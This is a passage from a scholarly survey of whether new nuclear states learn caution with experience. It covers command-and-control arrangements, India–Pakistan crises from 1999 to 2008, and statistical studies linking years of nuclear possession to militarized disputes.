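Sagan also explained why organizations learn so little from near misses. The evidence is ambiguous, so after Goldsboro an officer could say that the safety devices had worked, since the bomb did not explode, or that they had almost failed. People who report a mistake risk blame, as do their commanders, so both have reason to describe it as minor. Secrecy then prevents other units from hearing about it. Sagan accepted that American forces had learned something from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but concluded that "the learning process was severely constrained".

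David Karl and Jordan Seng replied in the late 1990s that Sagan had drawn his evidence from the wrong kind of arsenal. The United States had thousands of weapons on alert around the world, while a new nuclear state might have a dozen, kept disassembled at a few sites under people the leader knows personally. Seng argued that such a state can protect its weapons by hiding them, so it does not need complicated arrangements to launch them quickly. If so, small arsenals mostly lack the conditions for the accidents Perrow described.

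Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, doubted that small arsenals would stay so simple. A state that fears losing its few weapons in one attack has a reason to keep them assembled and to let local commanders fire them. Seng's argument therefore works best for a state that does not expect a surprise attack.

In their chapter for Narang and Sagan, Arceneaux and Feaver later compared eight nuclear states other than the two superpowers. They asked when military commanders gain the physical ability to use the weapons.

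| State | When commanders can use the weapons | Main safeguards or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At all times | No coded locks; submarine crews carry sealed instructions from the prime minister |
| France | At all times during the Cold War; disputed since | The president sends a code, but crews could apparently fire without it |
| China | Late in a crisis | Warheads kept apart from missiles, with a political officer in charge |
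| Israel | Late in a crisis, on thin evidence | Civilians held the nuclear cores in the early years |
| South Africa | Late in a crisis | The two halves of each bomb sat in separate vaults |
| India | Late in a crisis | Civilian agencies held key parts, at least until the mid-2000s |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | Weapons partly disassembled in peacetime |
| North Korea | Probably early in a crisis | Party officials hold the warheads; no known coded locks |

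The South African case supports Karl and Seng's argument well. To assemble a bomb, officials needed codes that the president sent separately through the defence and energy ministers, and a mechanical lock blocked the firing mechanism until someone removed it. A country with six bombs could manage these controls. China is a counterexample, since its arsenal was very small in 1966, when it fired a live warhead over inhabited areas.

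The table gives little support to the idea that control tightens with experience. Britain and France have had the bomb longest of the eight and give their officers the most freedom. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute this partly to bureaucratic inertia, and note that the British military resisted coded locks. For decades a British airman could arm a bomb with little more than a cylindrical key like one for a bicycle lock. This freedom may pose little danger, because both countries have stable governments and professional forces.

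As their arsenals matured, some states gained skill and confidence and gave up safe arrangements to make their weapons quicker to fire. Christopher Clary observes in the same volume that many of them first stored their weapons in pieces and later decided that readiness mattered more. The United States did this when it adopted sealed weapons. More recently, India has begun to put missiles in sealed canisters with their warheads already attached.

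No state has yet suffered an accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosion, as Waltz's side predicted. Arceneaux and Feaver concede this but add that several states have adopted the loose arrangements that Sagan's side feared.

### Whether safety can be taught

In the early 1990s, Feaver suggested that new nuclear states might learn by studying the superpowers' methods. Arceneaux and Feaver find that this happened only in part, and that states changed what they borrowed to suit their own plans. India and Israel probably developed their own coded locks. Britain had easy access to American ideas but did not adopt the locks for its own weapons.

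Direct help has been rarer. The best-known case is France, which began to receive secret American advice in the early 1970s. American law limited what officials could pass on, so they used a method called negative guidance, in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans indicated whether the plans were on the right track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in 1989. The Americans advised on missiles and smaller warheads as well as safety. The case shows that one nuclear state can teach another if they trust each other, but France was an ally that already had more than ten years of nuclear experience.

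Pakistan was a harder case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or sympathetic insiders might seize Pakistani weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard them. The money paid for training and for equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The United States also considered sharing PALs but decided against it.

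One obstacle was Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans helping others to get the bomb. The treaty counts as nuclear states only those that exploded a device before 1967, so France qualifies, but Pakistan, India and North Korea cannot unless the treaty changes. Bell and Miller note that Washington took Article I to rule out helping Pakistan with PALs. A narrower reading seems possible, since a lock does not help anyone to build a bomb, but explaining how to fit one deep inside a warhead could reveal a good deal about warhead design.

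Pakistan refused American locks because its officials suspected that they might contain a hidden switch that could disable the weapons in a war. Even a lock without such a switch could have been unwelcome, because Pakistan plans to be able to use nuclear weapons early in a war with India. Its engineers instead built a simpler code lock, which technical teams at the bases can probably bypass. Bell and Miller expect North Korea to be just as suspicious of American advice, since an arsenal that is slower to use is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack.

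Governments that could teach safety also worry about seeming to reward a country for building the bomb. If a new nuclear state can expect help with its weapons, others may find the bomb more attractive. A government may also be tempted to move its weapons around more in a crisis if they are safer, as the United States could do with its locked weapons in Europe. Potential helpers have to weigh these risks against the danger of leaving a new arsenal poorly guarded, and the balance probably depends on the kind of help. Help with fences and guard training, for example, reveals little about warheads and does not make them quicker to fire.

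Even established cooperation on nuclear security depends on politics. The United States and Russia worked closely together after the Cold War, but Bell and Miller report that this cooperation broke down as relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### A missile into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which carried no warhead, flew more than 100 kilometres beyond the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu. Nobody was hurt. Pakistan announced the incident the next day and asked why India had given no warning. India did not confirm the launch until 11 March, and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

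The BrahMos is a conventional weapon, so the accident does not show that India's nuclear weapons are badly guarded. But Pakistani officers watching it on radar could not have been sure what it carried, and in a crisis they might have assumed it was nuclear. India had tested nuclear weapons 24 years earlier, but its agreements with Pakistan on reporting nuclear accidents and giving notice of ballistic missile tests did not cover the accidental launch of a cruise missile.

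Pakistan did not retaliate. Its restraint may reflect two decades of dealing with a nuclear neighbour, but restraint was also easier because the missile had done little damage and relations were fairly calm. In August 2022 the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. It later told a court that the crew had left the missiles connected to the launch circuit. Sagan's theory predicts that the crew will be blamed, and that blame gives the next crew a reason to keep quiet about a smaller mistake.

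## India and Pakistan in their first decade after testing, 1998–2008

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan announced six tests of its own at the end of that month. Both governments had more than fifty years of other countries' nuclear history to study, and they quickly put some of it to use. They made promises in February 1999, but by May they were fighting each other in Kashmir. The agreements that grew out of those promises did not cover India's stray missile in 2022.

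Khan and Jacobs consider domestic politics the most important cause of the tests. Indian leaders saw nuclear weapons as a mark of a rising power, and Pakistani leaders thought it would be political suicide to leave India's tests unanswered. Neither country had prepared well for what followed.

### The Lahore promises

In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. In the *Lahore Declaration* (1999) the two leaders recognized that nuclear weapons added to their responsibility for avoiding conflict. Their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum promising that each country would tell the other at once about any nuclear accident that might cause fallout or start a war, and would give notice of ballistic missile tests. The two countries would also negotiate an agreement on incidents at sea, improve their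 communication links and discuss their nuclear doctrines. Experts were to work out the details by mid-1999.

Much of this resembles what Washington and Moscow agreed to between 1963 and 1972. The superpowers signed their accidents agreement 22 years after the first Soviet test, while India and Pakistan promised one within a year of testing. Vajpayee also seemed to have learned the lesson the learning hypothesis predicts. Bell and Miller, in their chapter in Narang and Sagan's volume, quote him saying in 1999 that the nuclear weapon "helps in preserving the peace".

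But the Pakistani army was already preparing an operation in Kashmir. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that the preparations had begun before the winter (Sood 2026, in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*). His account gives an Indian view of the decade's crises. The Lahore agreements therefore show what the two prime ministers and their diplomats had learned from the Cold War, but show little about the generals who controlled Pakistan's weapons.

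### Kargil

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. They occupied heights above the road that supplies Indian forces farther east. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants. India attacked uphill with infantry and artillery. From 26 May it also used aircraft, which had orders to stay on the Indian side of the line. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting, enough for scholars to count it as a war.

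At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" to defend its territory. He had signed the Lahore memorandum three months earlier. A Pakistani spokesman soon said that Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, who was on President Clinton's National Security Council staff, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations. But General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, denied moving any nuclear weapons. In early July Sharif flew to Washington for help. Clinton told him to withdraw, and by the end of the month the intruders had gone.

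The 1999 Kargil war changed India's thinking more than its declarations suggested. Soon afterwards the government published a draft doctrine that promised never to use nuclear weapons first. But officials had also concluded that nuclear states could fight a limited war and that India could win one. India held an official inquiry into the war, including India's intelligence failure, and published a report.

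Pakistan, whose plan had failed, held no such inquiry. Bell and Miller cite the Pakistani scholar Hasan-Askari Rizvi, who thought Sharif feared opposition from the army, which overthrew him in October. The war had also exposed both countries' lack of clear arrangements for alerting their nuclear forces, and Pakistan did act on that problem. According to Khan and Jacobs, Pakistan decided that firm command and control mattered more than a published doctrine, while India declared a doctrine and disclosed little about its command system.

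### The standoff of 2001–2002

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammad, and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects. It sent its army to the border, Pakistan did the same, and nearly a million soldiers faced each other. Musharraf, who had ruled Pakistan since the coup, banned both groups in January. On 14 May attackers killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp, many of them soldiers' wives and children, and war again seemed close. In early June the American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, persuaded Musharraf to promise to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir, and tensions eased. India began withdrawing most of its troops in October.

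Leaders on both sides talked about nuclear war. India's defence minister said that his country could survive a strike and hit back, after which "Pakistan would be finished", and Musharraf told a German magazine that using the bomb was possible as a last resort. Still, Sood finds signs of restraint. On 1 January the two governments exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities, as an older agreement required. Even during the crisis, they warned each other of missile tests, as they had promised at Lahore, three years before a formal agreement obliged them to.

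Pakistan also made its conditions for nuclear use public. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, head of the Strategic Plans Division, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state were at stake. He described four ways in which India could create such a threat:

- capturing a large part of Pakistan's territory
- destroying a large part of its armed forces
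- strangling its economy
- causing major internal unrest

Publishing conditions like these can reduce the risk of miscalculation. But an economic blockade or internal unrest is much less serious than an invasion, so Bell and Miller see the list as evidence that Pakistan had not learned to reserve its weapons for the most extreme threats.

The two governments drew opposite lessons. Indian officials thought that mobilizing the army had forced Pakistan to change its policies, though some dismissed the changes as cosmetic. Pakistani officials thought that their own mobilization and their nuclear weapons had deterred an attack. Khan and Jacobs call both lessons exaggerated and ask whether foreign intervention had prevented the war instead.

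India was also unhappy with the mobilization, which had cost about 65 billion rupees ($1.5 billion) and caused 798 casualties without a battle. Indian reserve units had needed more than a month to reach their positions, which gave Pakistan time to prepare. The Indian army therefore looked for a faster option. Under an idea called Cold Start, brigade-sized forces would make shallow attacks into Pakistan within days, before Pakistan was ready, and stop short of a threat grave enough to provoke a nuclear response. Bell and Miller treat Cold Start as a doctrine that India adopted, while Sood points out that Indian officials denied adopting it. Pakistan was not reassured by the denial and used Cold Start to justify developing short-range nuclear missiles.

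In early 2003 India revised its nuclear doctrine. It promised "massive" retaliation, allowed a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack, and extended its threat of retaliation to cover a nuclear attack on Indian troops outside India. Scott Sagan noticed that the last change could support an offensive inside Pakistan, because it would deter Pakistan from using a nuclear weapon against Indian troops there.

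All this was learning in Levy's neutral sense, because experience changed a belief and that led to a new policy. It was also simple learning, because India was looking for better means to the same end, punishing Pakistan for militant attacks. But it made Indian policy bolder, whereas the hypothesis predicts more caution.

### The Khan network, the ceasefire and Mumbai

In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. The scandal gave Pakistan another reason to tighten control over its nuclear establishment, and the army put more effort into screening staff, guarding sites and holding managers to account. Well-informed Indians told the researchers Khan and Jacobs that they admired the Strategic Plans Division. Its work is probably the best example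 of stabilizing learning in the decade. But it did little to reduce the risk of war, because an army can guard its warheads carefully and still support militants across the border.

Relations had meanwhile improved. A ceasefire along the Line of Control began in November 2003 and lasted about five years. In 2005 India and Pakistan signed the missile-test agreement they had promised at Lahore, and in 2007 they signed the accidents agreement. A bus service started between the two parts of Kashmir, and envoys discussed the territory's future in private. These steps look like the growing restraint the hypothesis predicts, but Musharraf also had a separate reason to keep the Indian border quiet, because the United States wanted Pakistani troops on the Afghan border.

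The calm ended in late November 2008, when ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba landed in Mumbai by boat and killed more than 170 people over three days. Indian agencies intercepted calls between the attackers and their handlers, and police captured one attacker alive. India concluded that Pakistan's military intelligence service had been involved. Pakistan arrested several of the group's leaders but denied that the service was involved.

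India did not attack Pakistan. Officials who were in Delhi at the time gave Sood different reasons. Some thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others thought India could not strike the group's leaders without killing civilians, and would gain more by getting foreign governments to pressure Pakistan.

| Crisis | Trigger | India's response | Nuclear signals |
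|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control | Ground and air attacks on its own side of the line | Veiled Pakistani threat; disputed reports of preparations |
| Standoff, 2001–02 | Militant attacks on parliament and an army camp | Mobilization lasting about ten months | Threats from both sides; missile tests |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Militant attack on a city | Diplomatic pressure | Very few |

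Judged only by fighting between the two armies, these crises became milder, which would fit the hypothesis if India and Pakistan count as new nuclear states from 1998. But militants triggered both of the later crises, and Pakistan continued to support militant groups throughout the decade. A study that counts only force used by states could miss much of this violence. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore be that Pakistan had stopped sending its own soldiers and was leaving the fighting to militants.

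### The Naval Postgraduate School project

The most direct attempt to find out what the two countries had learned was a project by the Naval Postgraduate School in California, funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. *A Decade of Nuclear Learning* (Davis 2009) records the project's first meeting, in February 2009, where Indian, Pakistani and American scholars and experts discussed nuclear decision-making, doctrine, command and control, and deterrence. Some participants had helped make their countries' nuclear decisions, so they knew things that outsiders did not, but they may also have wanted to defend their own record.

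The project treated the 1998 tests, Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff, the exposure of Khan's network and the Mumbai attacks as the five turning points of the decade. Khan and Jacobs summarize its findings as "a potentially destabilizing lack of adequate learning". They give nine conclusions, several of which concern how badly the two sides understood each other:

- The two countries did not share an assessment of each other's nuclear capabilities or fully understand why the other was enlarging its forces.
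- India believed that it could fight a limited war without provoking nuclear use, and Pakistan did not fully see how militant attacks could lead to a conventional war.
- Political leaders in both countries had a poor grasp of important nuclear questions.
- Existing communication arrangements prevented misunderstandings in peacetime but did not contain crises.
- American intervention ended almost every crisis.

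The participants thought India and Pakistan had learned mainly by testing each other's limits in repeated crises. Some doubted that the crises were far enough apart for the two countries to learn anything properly.

American intervention also affected what India and Pakistan could learn from their crises. In 1990, during an earlier crisis over Kashmir, the deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, had warned Pakistan that it lost to India in every American war game. He also told India that any provocation could get out of control, and tensions subsided within two weeks. After several such interventions, each government could reasonably expect Washington to step in again, and so had less reason to become careful. Feroz Khan, one of the project's leaders, had already named this reliance on Washington the independence–dependence paradox. India and Pakistan had acquired nuclear weapons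 to defend themselves, yet they relied on a third country to end their crises.

### Kapur against Ganguly and Hagerty

Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons caused these crises or kept them small. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) starts from a puzzle about the stability–instability paradox. In Cold War Europe, the paradox favored the side with stronger conventional forces. If nuclear escalation was very unlikely, nuclear weapons no longer deterred a conventional attack, so the Soviet Union might have been tempted to start one. The same logic predicts that India, which has the stronger conventional forces in South Asia, would be bold and Pakistan careful, but it was Pakistan that acted boldly while India held back.

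Kapur argues that Pakistan could attack on a small scale because the danger of nuclear escalation was substantial. A small Pakistani attack was unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately, but a full Indian invasion in response might have done so, and Pakistan could therefore expect India to limit its reply. The danger also attracted foreign mediators, who might win Pakistan a better settlement in Kashmir than it could win alone. If Kapur is right, reducing the risk of nuclear war in South Asia does not necessarily make small wars there more likely.

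In *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (2008), Kapur added that the crises had pushed India toward a more aggressive conventional strategy. He also denied that nuclear deterrence was the main reason they had not become larger wars.

The political scientist Sumit Ganguly, in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* (2008), argues that deterrence was the main reason India confined the 1999 war to Kargil. He and Devin Hagerty had defended a similar view in their 2005 book *Fearful Symmetry*. Ganguly's best evidence is a comparison with 1965, when Pakistan also sent infiltrators into Kashmir. Within a week of that war's start, the Indian army attacked across the international border and reached the outskirts of Lahore. India was in a weak position then, with an untested prime minister and an army still recovering from its defeat by China in 1962. By 1999 it had much stronger forces, including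 two strike corps ready in Punjab, but it kept the fighting to Kargil even though this exposed its pilots to more ground fire.

Ganguly infers that Indian leaders feared nuclear escalation, though he admits that no clear public statement proves it. India had another reason to stay on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, because its restraint helped turn foreign opinion against Pakistan. The evidence for 2002 is stronger. Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border, though he doubted it would use them.

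Ganguly also questions whether the bomb made Pakistan bolder. Pakistan's support for militants grew in the 1990s as its arsenal developed, but the end of the Soviet war in Afghanistan had freed military resources, and a local uprising in Kashmir gave Pakistan an opportunity. This is a fair objection to Kapur, although Ganguly accepts that nuclear weapons may have emboldened Pakistani leaders.

The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because the same fear of escalation could encourage a small attack and discourage a large reply. Neither position depends on learning. India held back at Kargil a year after its tests, so the bomb may have made Indian leaders cautious from the start, as Waltz's followers would expect.

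Vipin Narang puts more weight on how a country plans to use its nuclear weapons than on whether it has them. In *Posturing for Peace?* (2009), he argues that Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack let it pursue its aims more aggressively and led to more frequent and intense crises. This helps explain why Pakistan grew bolder after 1998, about a decade after it could first assemble a weapon. It also suggests that experience may matter less than the strategy a state chooses.

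### Why the Cold War record did not prevent a war

Secrecy helps explain why nobody stopped the Kargil operation, which was a bad plan, but not why the generals wanted to carry it out. Only a few generals planned it, and they probably did not brief Sharif fully, although the evidence about him is contradictory. Salik, whom Bell and Miller cite, writes that secrecy had discouraged discussion of nuclear doctrine even inside the Pakistani government. Officials had access to American and NATO writings, but their doctrine lagged well behind their weapons.

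The rivalry over Kashmir explains that better. Pakistan's founders meant it to be a homeland for South Asia's Muslims, and many Pakistanis see it as incomplete without Kashmir. India regards its rule over a Muslim-majority state as proof that it is secular. Washington and Moscow had no comparable claim to each other's territory, and they had largely settled their worst quarrel, over Germany, by the end of 1963.

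The rivalry also influenced what India and Pakistan took from the Cold War. Pakistan's policy of first use resembled NATO's, since both were meant to offset an enemy's larger conventional forces. India's threat to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons followed American practice. The two countries learned from others, but they adopted aggressive policies as well as safety measures.

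Indian participants in the Naval Postgraduate School project also objected that Cold War models did not fit an opponent willing to use terrorism. Kargil supports their objection. Vajpayee and Sharif spoke by telephone on 24 and 28 May 1999, and senior officers from the two sides also talked during the fighting. The superpowers' hotline was meant for exchanges like these, but in both calls Sharif said his army was not involved. By the second call, India had recorded Musharraf discussing the operation on the telephone.

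## Statistical tests of experience and conflict, 2009–2026

India and Pakistan fought a war a year after their 1998 nuclear tests, but one rivalry cannot show whether new nuclear states are generally more dangerous than old ones. In 2009 the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published several studies of this question that used data on many countries. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) tested it most directly, by examining whether the length of time a state has had the bomb affects its behaviour and that of its opponents.

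### Horowitz's test

Horowitz studied militarized disputes, in which a challenger is the first to threaten or use force against a target. If the target responds with military action, researchers call the dispute reciprocated. Horowitz looked at how the chance of reciprocation changes with a state's years of nuclear experience, as well as whether it has nuclear weapons.

In its simplest form, such a test is an equation with two terms for nuclear weapons:

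log-odds of reciprocation = a + b × (1 if the state has the bomb, 0 if not) + c × (years since it got the bomb) + other influences

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If b is positive and c is negative, the bomb makes reciprocation more likely at first, but the effect declines every year and eventually becomes negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all challenges normally meet a military response, that b is 0.6 and that c is −0.03. The chance of a response would be about 65 percent in the year a state got the bomb, 57 percent after ten years, 50 percent after twenty and 35 percent after forty.

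Horowitz found, using several statistical models, that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond militarily to a challenge, and that other states were significantly more likely to respond militarily to challenges from them. The effect reversed over time. This is probably the best statistical support for the learning hypothesis, because it concerns experience with the bomb and not just possession of it.

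A test like this also has to allow for other influences on reciprocation. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, studied disputes from 1816 to 1980 and found that targets were less likely to respond when the challenger was a democracy. The challenger's status as a major or minor power made about as much difference. The five oldest nuclear states are all major powers, and three of them are democracies. Leaving power and regime type out of a model could therefore make their effects look like effects of experience. Including them helps, but the data contain few minor powers with long nuclear experience, so the effects of power and experience are hard to separate completely.

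### What a military response means

A higher rate of reciprocation often means more danger, since a dispute is harder to control once both sides have moved forces. But the rate does not measure how often disputes begin. Suppose a new nuclear state faces two challenges a year and responds to 60 percent of them, while an older one faces five and responds to 40 percent. The new state would average 1.2 two-sided disputes a year, and the older one would average 2. The rate also ignores severity. A bombing raid that the victim does not answer counts as unreciprocated, while an exchange of threats counts as reciprocated even if nobody fires.

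The result for challengers is especially hard to interpret as restraint. Schultz used reciprocation as a clue to what the target believes, because a government that suspects a bluff is more likely to resist. On this reading, other states at first doubt a new nuclear state's threats but later take them seriously, so the experienced state gets its way more often without a fight. That may make each dispute less likely to become a war, but it looks more like successful intimidation than caution, and a state that finds its threats work may make more of them.

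An experienced state may also have learned to challenge only countries that will give in. Schultz considered this possibility for democracies and tentatively ruled it out. For nuclear states it would be a kind of learning, but about which countries to challenge. The result for nuclear states that are themselves challenged fits the hypothesis better, because a government that lets a challenge pass shows some restraint. But a state with a large arsenal may mostly attract minor challenges that it can safely ignore.

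Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, identified problems with the datasets that researchers most often use to study threats, including the militarized dispute data. They found few successful threats by democracies in them, and few threats of any kind. They also concluded that the recorded outcomes do not properly measure whether a threat worked. They were criticizing research on democracy, but the criticism also weakens any claim that experienced nuclear states make more effective threats. It weakens the simpler finding that targets respond less often, but to a lesser degree.

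### Whether the bomb itself changes behaviour

States often seek nuclear weapons because they already have dangerous enemies, so simply comparing nuclear and non-nuclear states can make the bomb look more harmful than it is. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables. In this method, the researcher first predicts which states will acquire the bomb, using at least one factor that should have no other connection to disputes, and then relates the predictions to conflict. They found that nuclear weapons raise a state's diplomatic status but have little effect on whether it fights. The method depends on finding a factor with no other connection to disputes, which is difficult in international politics.

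This result does not directly contradict Horowitz's. If nuclear weapons make a state more dangerous in its first years and less dangerous later, the average effect over all its years could be close to zero.

Some of the calm around a nuclear state may come from its opponents' caution rather than from anything its own leaders have learned. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) used data on all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and adjusted for two possible biases in the sample. They found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from violence, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur.

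In a simpler comparison on the political science site Good Authority, James Fearon calculated how many militarized disputes each nuclear state had per year before and after it got the bomb, using data through 2001. The rate fell for China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Britain, and rose for the Soviet Union and South Africa. The period he studied included no years before the bomb for the United States and only four for the Soviet Union. The pattern was much the same when he counted only disputes that the state had started. After he adjusted for economic size, lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends, having the bomb was associated with about half a dispute fewer per year, a result close to statistically significant.

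Fearon's figures count against the view that the bomb makes most states aggressive. They are weaker evidence about the effect of experience, because he averaged each state's nuclear years together. A conflict-ridden first decade followed by several quiet ones would still produce a decline. For India and Pakistan, the averages also depend on which year is counted as the start of their nuclear period.

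Robert Rauchhaus, whose study appeared in the same 2009 issue as Horowitz's, compared pairs of states. One of his estimates implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. An estimate that large usually means the data contain too few wars for the method. If one group has no wars at all, a larger reduction in risk always fits the data slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit.

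Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used more suitable methods, and the enormous effect disappeared. Pairs with two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, nor significantly more or less prone to smaller conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state did have more low-level conflict, though not more war. Bell and Miller think this is because states expand their interests after they get the bomb, not because the bomb protects them while they provoke stronger opponents. If so, new nuclear states get into more disputes because they have more interests to pursue, and experience will not necessarily change that.

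### Danger before the first weapon

The years just before a state acquires nuclear weapons may be more dangerous for it than the years just after. In a study of militarized conflict across many countries, Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012) found that other states become more likely to attack a country, especially over territory, as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons. Once it has them, the risk drops sharply, though not below the risk for states that never sought them. Beardsley and Asal also found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises.

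Sobek and his colleagues explain this as a bargaining problem. A rival that is currently stronger expects to be weaker once the programme succeeds, so it has a reason to settle old disputes by force while it still can. The American debate about attacking China's programme before 1964 followed this logic.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Rose (2026), in *The Third Nuclear Age*, uses these strikes to illustrate his view that proliferation is always most dangerous when a country is about to cross the nuclear threshold. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so a study of nuclear experience would count it as having zero years. The United States had been a nuclear state for 80 years and Israel for about 58. That experience may have helped them judge that there was no risk of nuclear retaliation, but it did not make them reluctant to use force.

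One case cannot confirm a statistical pattern, and other countries have completed nuclear programmes without being bombed. But if Sobek and his colleagues are right, much of the danger comes from rivals who fear losing an advantage and has little to do with a new state's inexperience. Some of the early rise that Horowitz found could even be left over from the years of the programme, since the hostility built up then will not vanish when the programme succeeds. The two findings are also compatible, since a state may be most likely to suffer an attack just before it gets the bomb and most likely to behave rashly just after.

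Fearon wrote his post during an earlier debate about attacking Iran. He thought an attack would probably guarantee that Iran kept trying until it had a weapon. If he was right, striking a programme may prolong the dangerous period.

### Synthetic rivals

Another weakness of most studies of pairs is that they pool all pairs of countries and give them equal weight. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, give the example of Botswana and Costa Rica, which are unlikely ever to fight or build the bomb but count as much as India and Pakistan. Their peaceful record becomes part of the baseline against which nuclear rivals are compared. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010, 13,813 pairs had no nuclear member and only 44 ever had two.

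In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, conflict between nuclear states is concentrated in a few pairs. They score each year by the hostility and deaths in a pair's disputes. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict. India and Pakistan account for about 2 percent of the years in which both members of a pair had the bomb, but for roughly a quarter of the total conflict score. Adding the US-Russia and US-China pairs raises the share to about two-thirds, so general claims about nuclear pairs rest largely on these three rivalries.

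Bailo and Goldsmith instead used synthetic control. For each nuclear rivalry, they constructed a weighted average of other pairs of states whose conflict record closely matched that of the rivals before both had nuclear weapons. They then used the average's later record to estimate what would have happened if the second state had not acquired the bomb.

| Pair | Both nuclear from | Largest parts of the mixture | Conflict afterwards |
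|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%) | Well above the mixture |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%) | Close to the mixture, near zero |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%) | Below the mixture |

The study tested the stability–instability paradox, but it also bears on the learning hypothesis. If inexperience makes a nuclear state dangerous, conflict should usually jump soon after the state gets the bomb. It did in only one of the three cases. The North Korean result deserves less weight because it covers just four years, 2007 to 2010, and the match with the mixture before 2006 was rough. The China–India result covers more than two decades, but the two countries had little reason to fight in that period, and inexperience may matter only where there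 is a serious quarrel.

Even the increase for India and Pakistan comes partly from how Bailo and Goldsmith measure conflict. The dispute data put every war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the same top category, so the wars of 1965 and 1971 score no higher for deaths than Kargil, although they killed more people. The measure is also a five-year average, and Kargil came after several violent years, while the earlier wars came after quiet ones. The increase shows that fighting became more constant after 1990, but India and Pakistan fought their largest wars before either had a usable nuclear weapon.

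Counting only direct fighting may also be misleading. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict. They added a measure of it to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely than other pairs to engage in it. Falling dispute counts may therefore partly reflect a shift to proxies, such as Pakistan's reliance on militants after Kargil. But Atwell and Logan compared nuclear pairs with other pairs, and only a comparison of younger and older nuclear pairs would show whether this shift grows with experience.

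### Counting the worst crises

Dispute data mix trivial incidents with grave ones, so the table below covers only the worst crises. It lists up to three for each nuclear state, chosen for the scale of the fighting or the danger of a wider war. The numbers in brackets show how many years the state had had the bomb.

| State | Counted from | Worst crises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Korea, 1950 (5); Berlin, 1961 (16); Cuba, 1962 (17) |
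| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | Cuba, 1962 (13); border fighting with China, 1969 (20); Ukraine, 2022 (73) |
| Britain | 1952 | Suez, 1956 (4); Falklands, 1982 (30) |
| France | 1960 | None comparable |
| China | 1964 | Border fighting with the Soviet Union, 1969 (5); Vietnam, 1979 (15) |
| Israel | 1967 | Clashes with Egypt and Soviet pilots, 1970 (3); Egypt and Syria, 1973 (6); Iran, 2025 (58) |
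| South Africa | 1979 | Angola, 1987 (8) |
| India | 1998 | Kargil, 1999 (1); standoff, 2001 (3); fighting with Pakistan, 2025 (27) |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Kargil, 1999 (1); standoff, 2001 (3); fighting with India, 2025 (27) |
| North Korea | 2006 | Sinking of a South Korean warship, 2010 (4); confrontation with the United States, 2017 (11) |

Half of the 22 entries fall within ten years of a state acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuclear states have spent far more time outside their first decade than in it, so the yearly rate is higher in the first decade. By 2025 the ten states had a combined total of about 100 years of first-decade experience, 91 years of second-decade experience and roughly 300 years after that.

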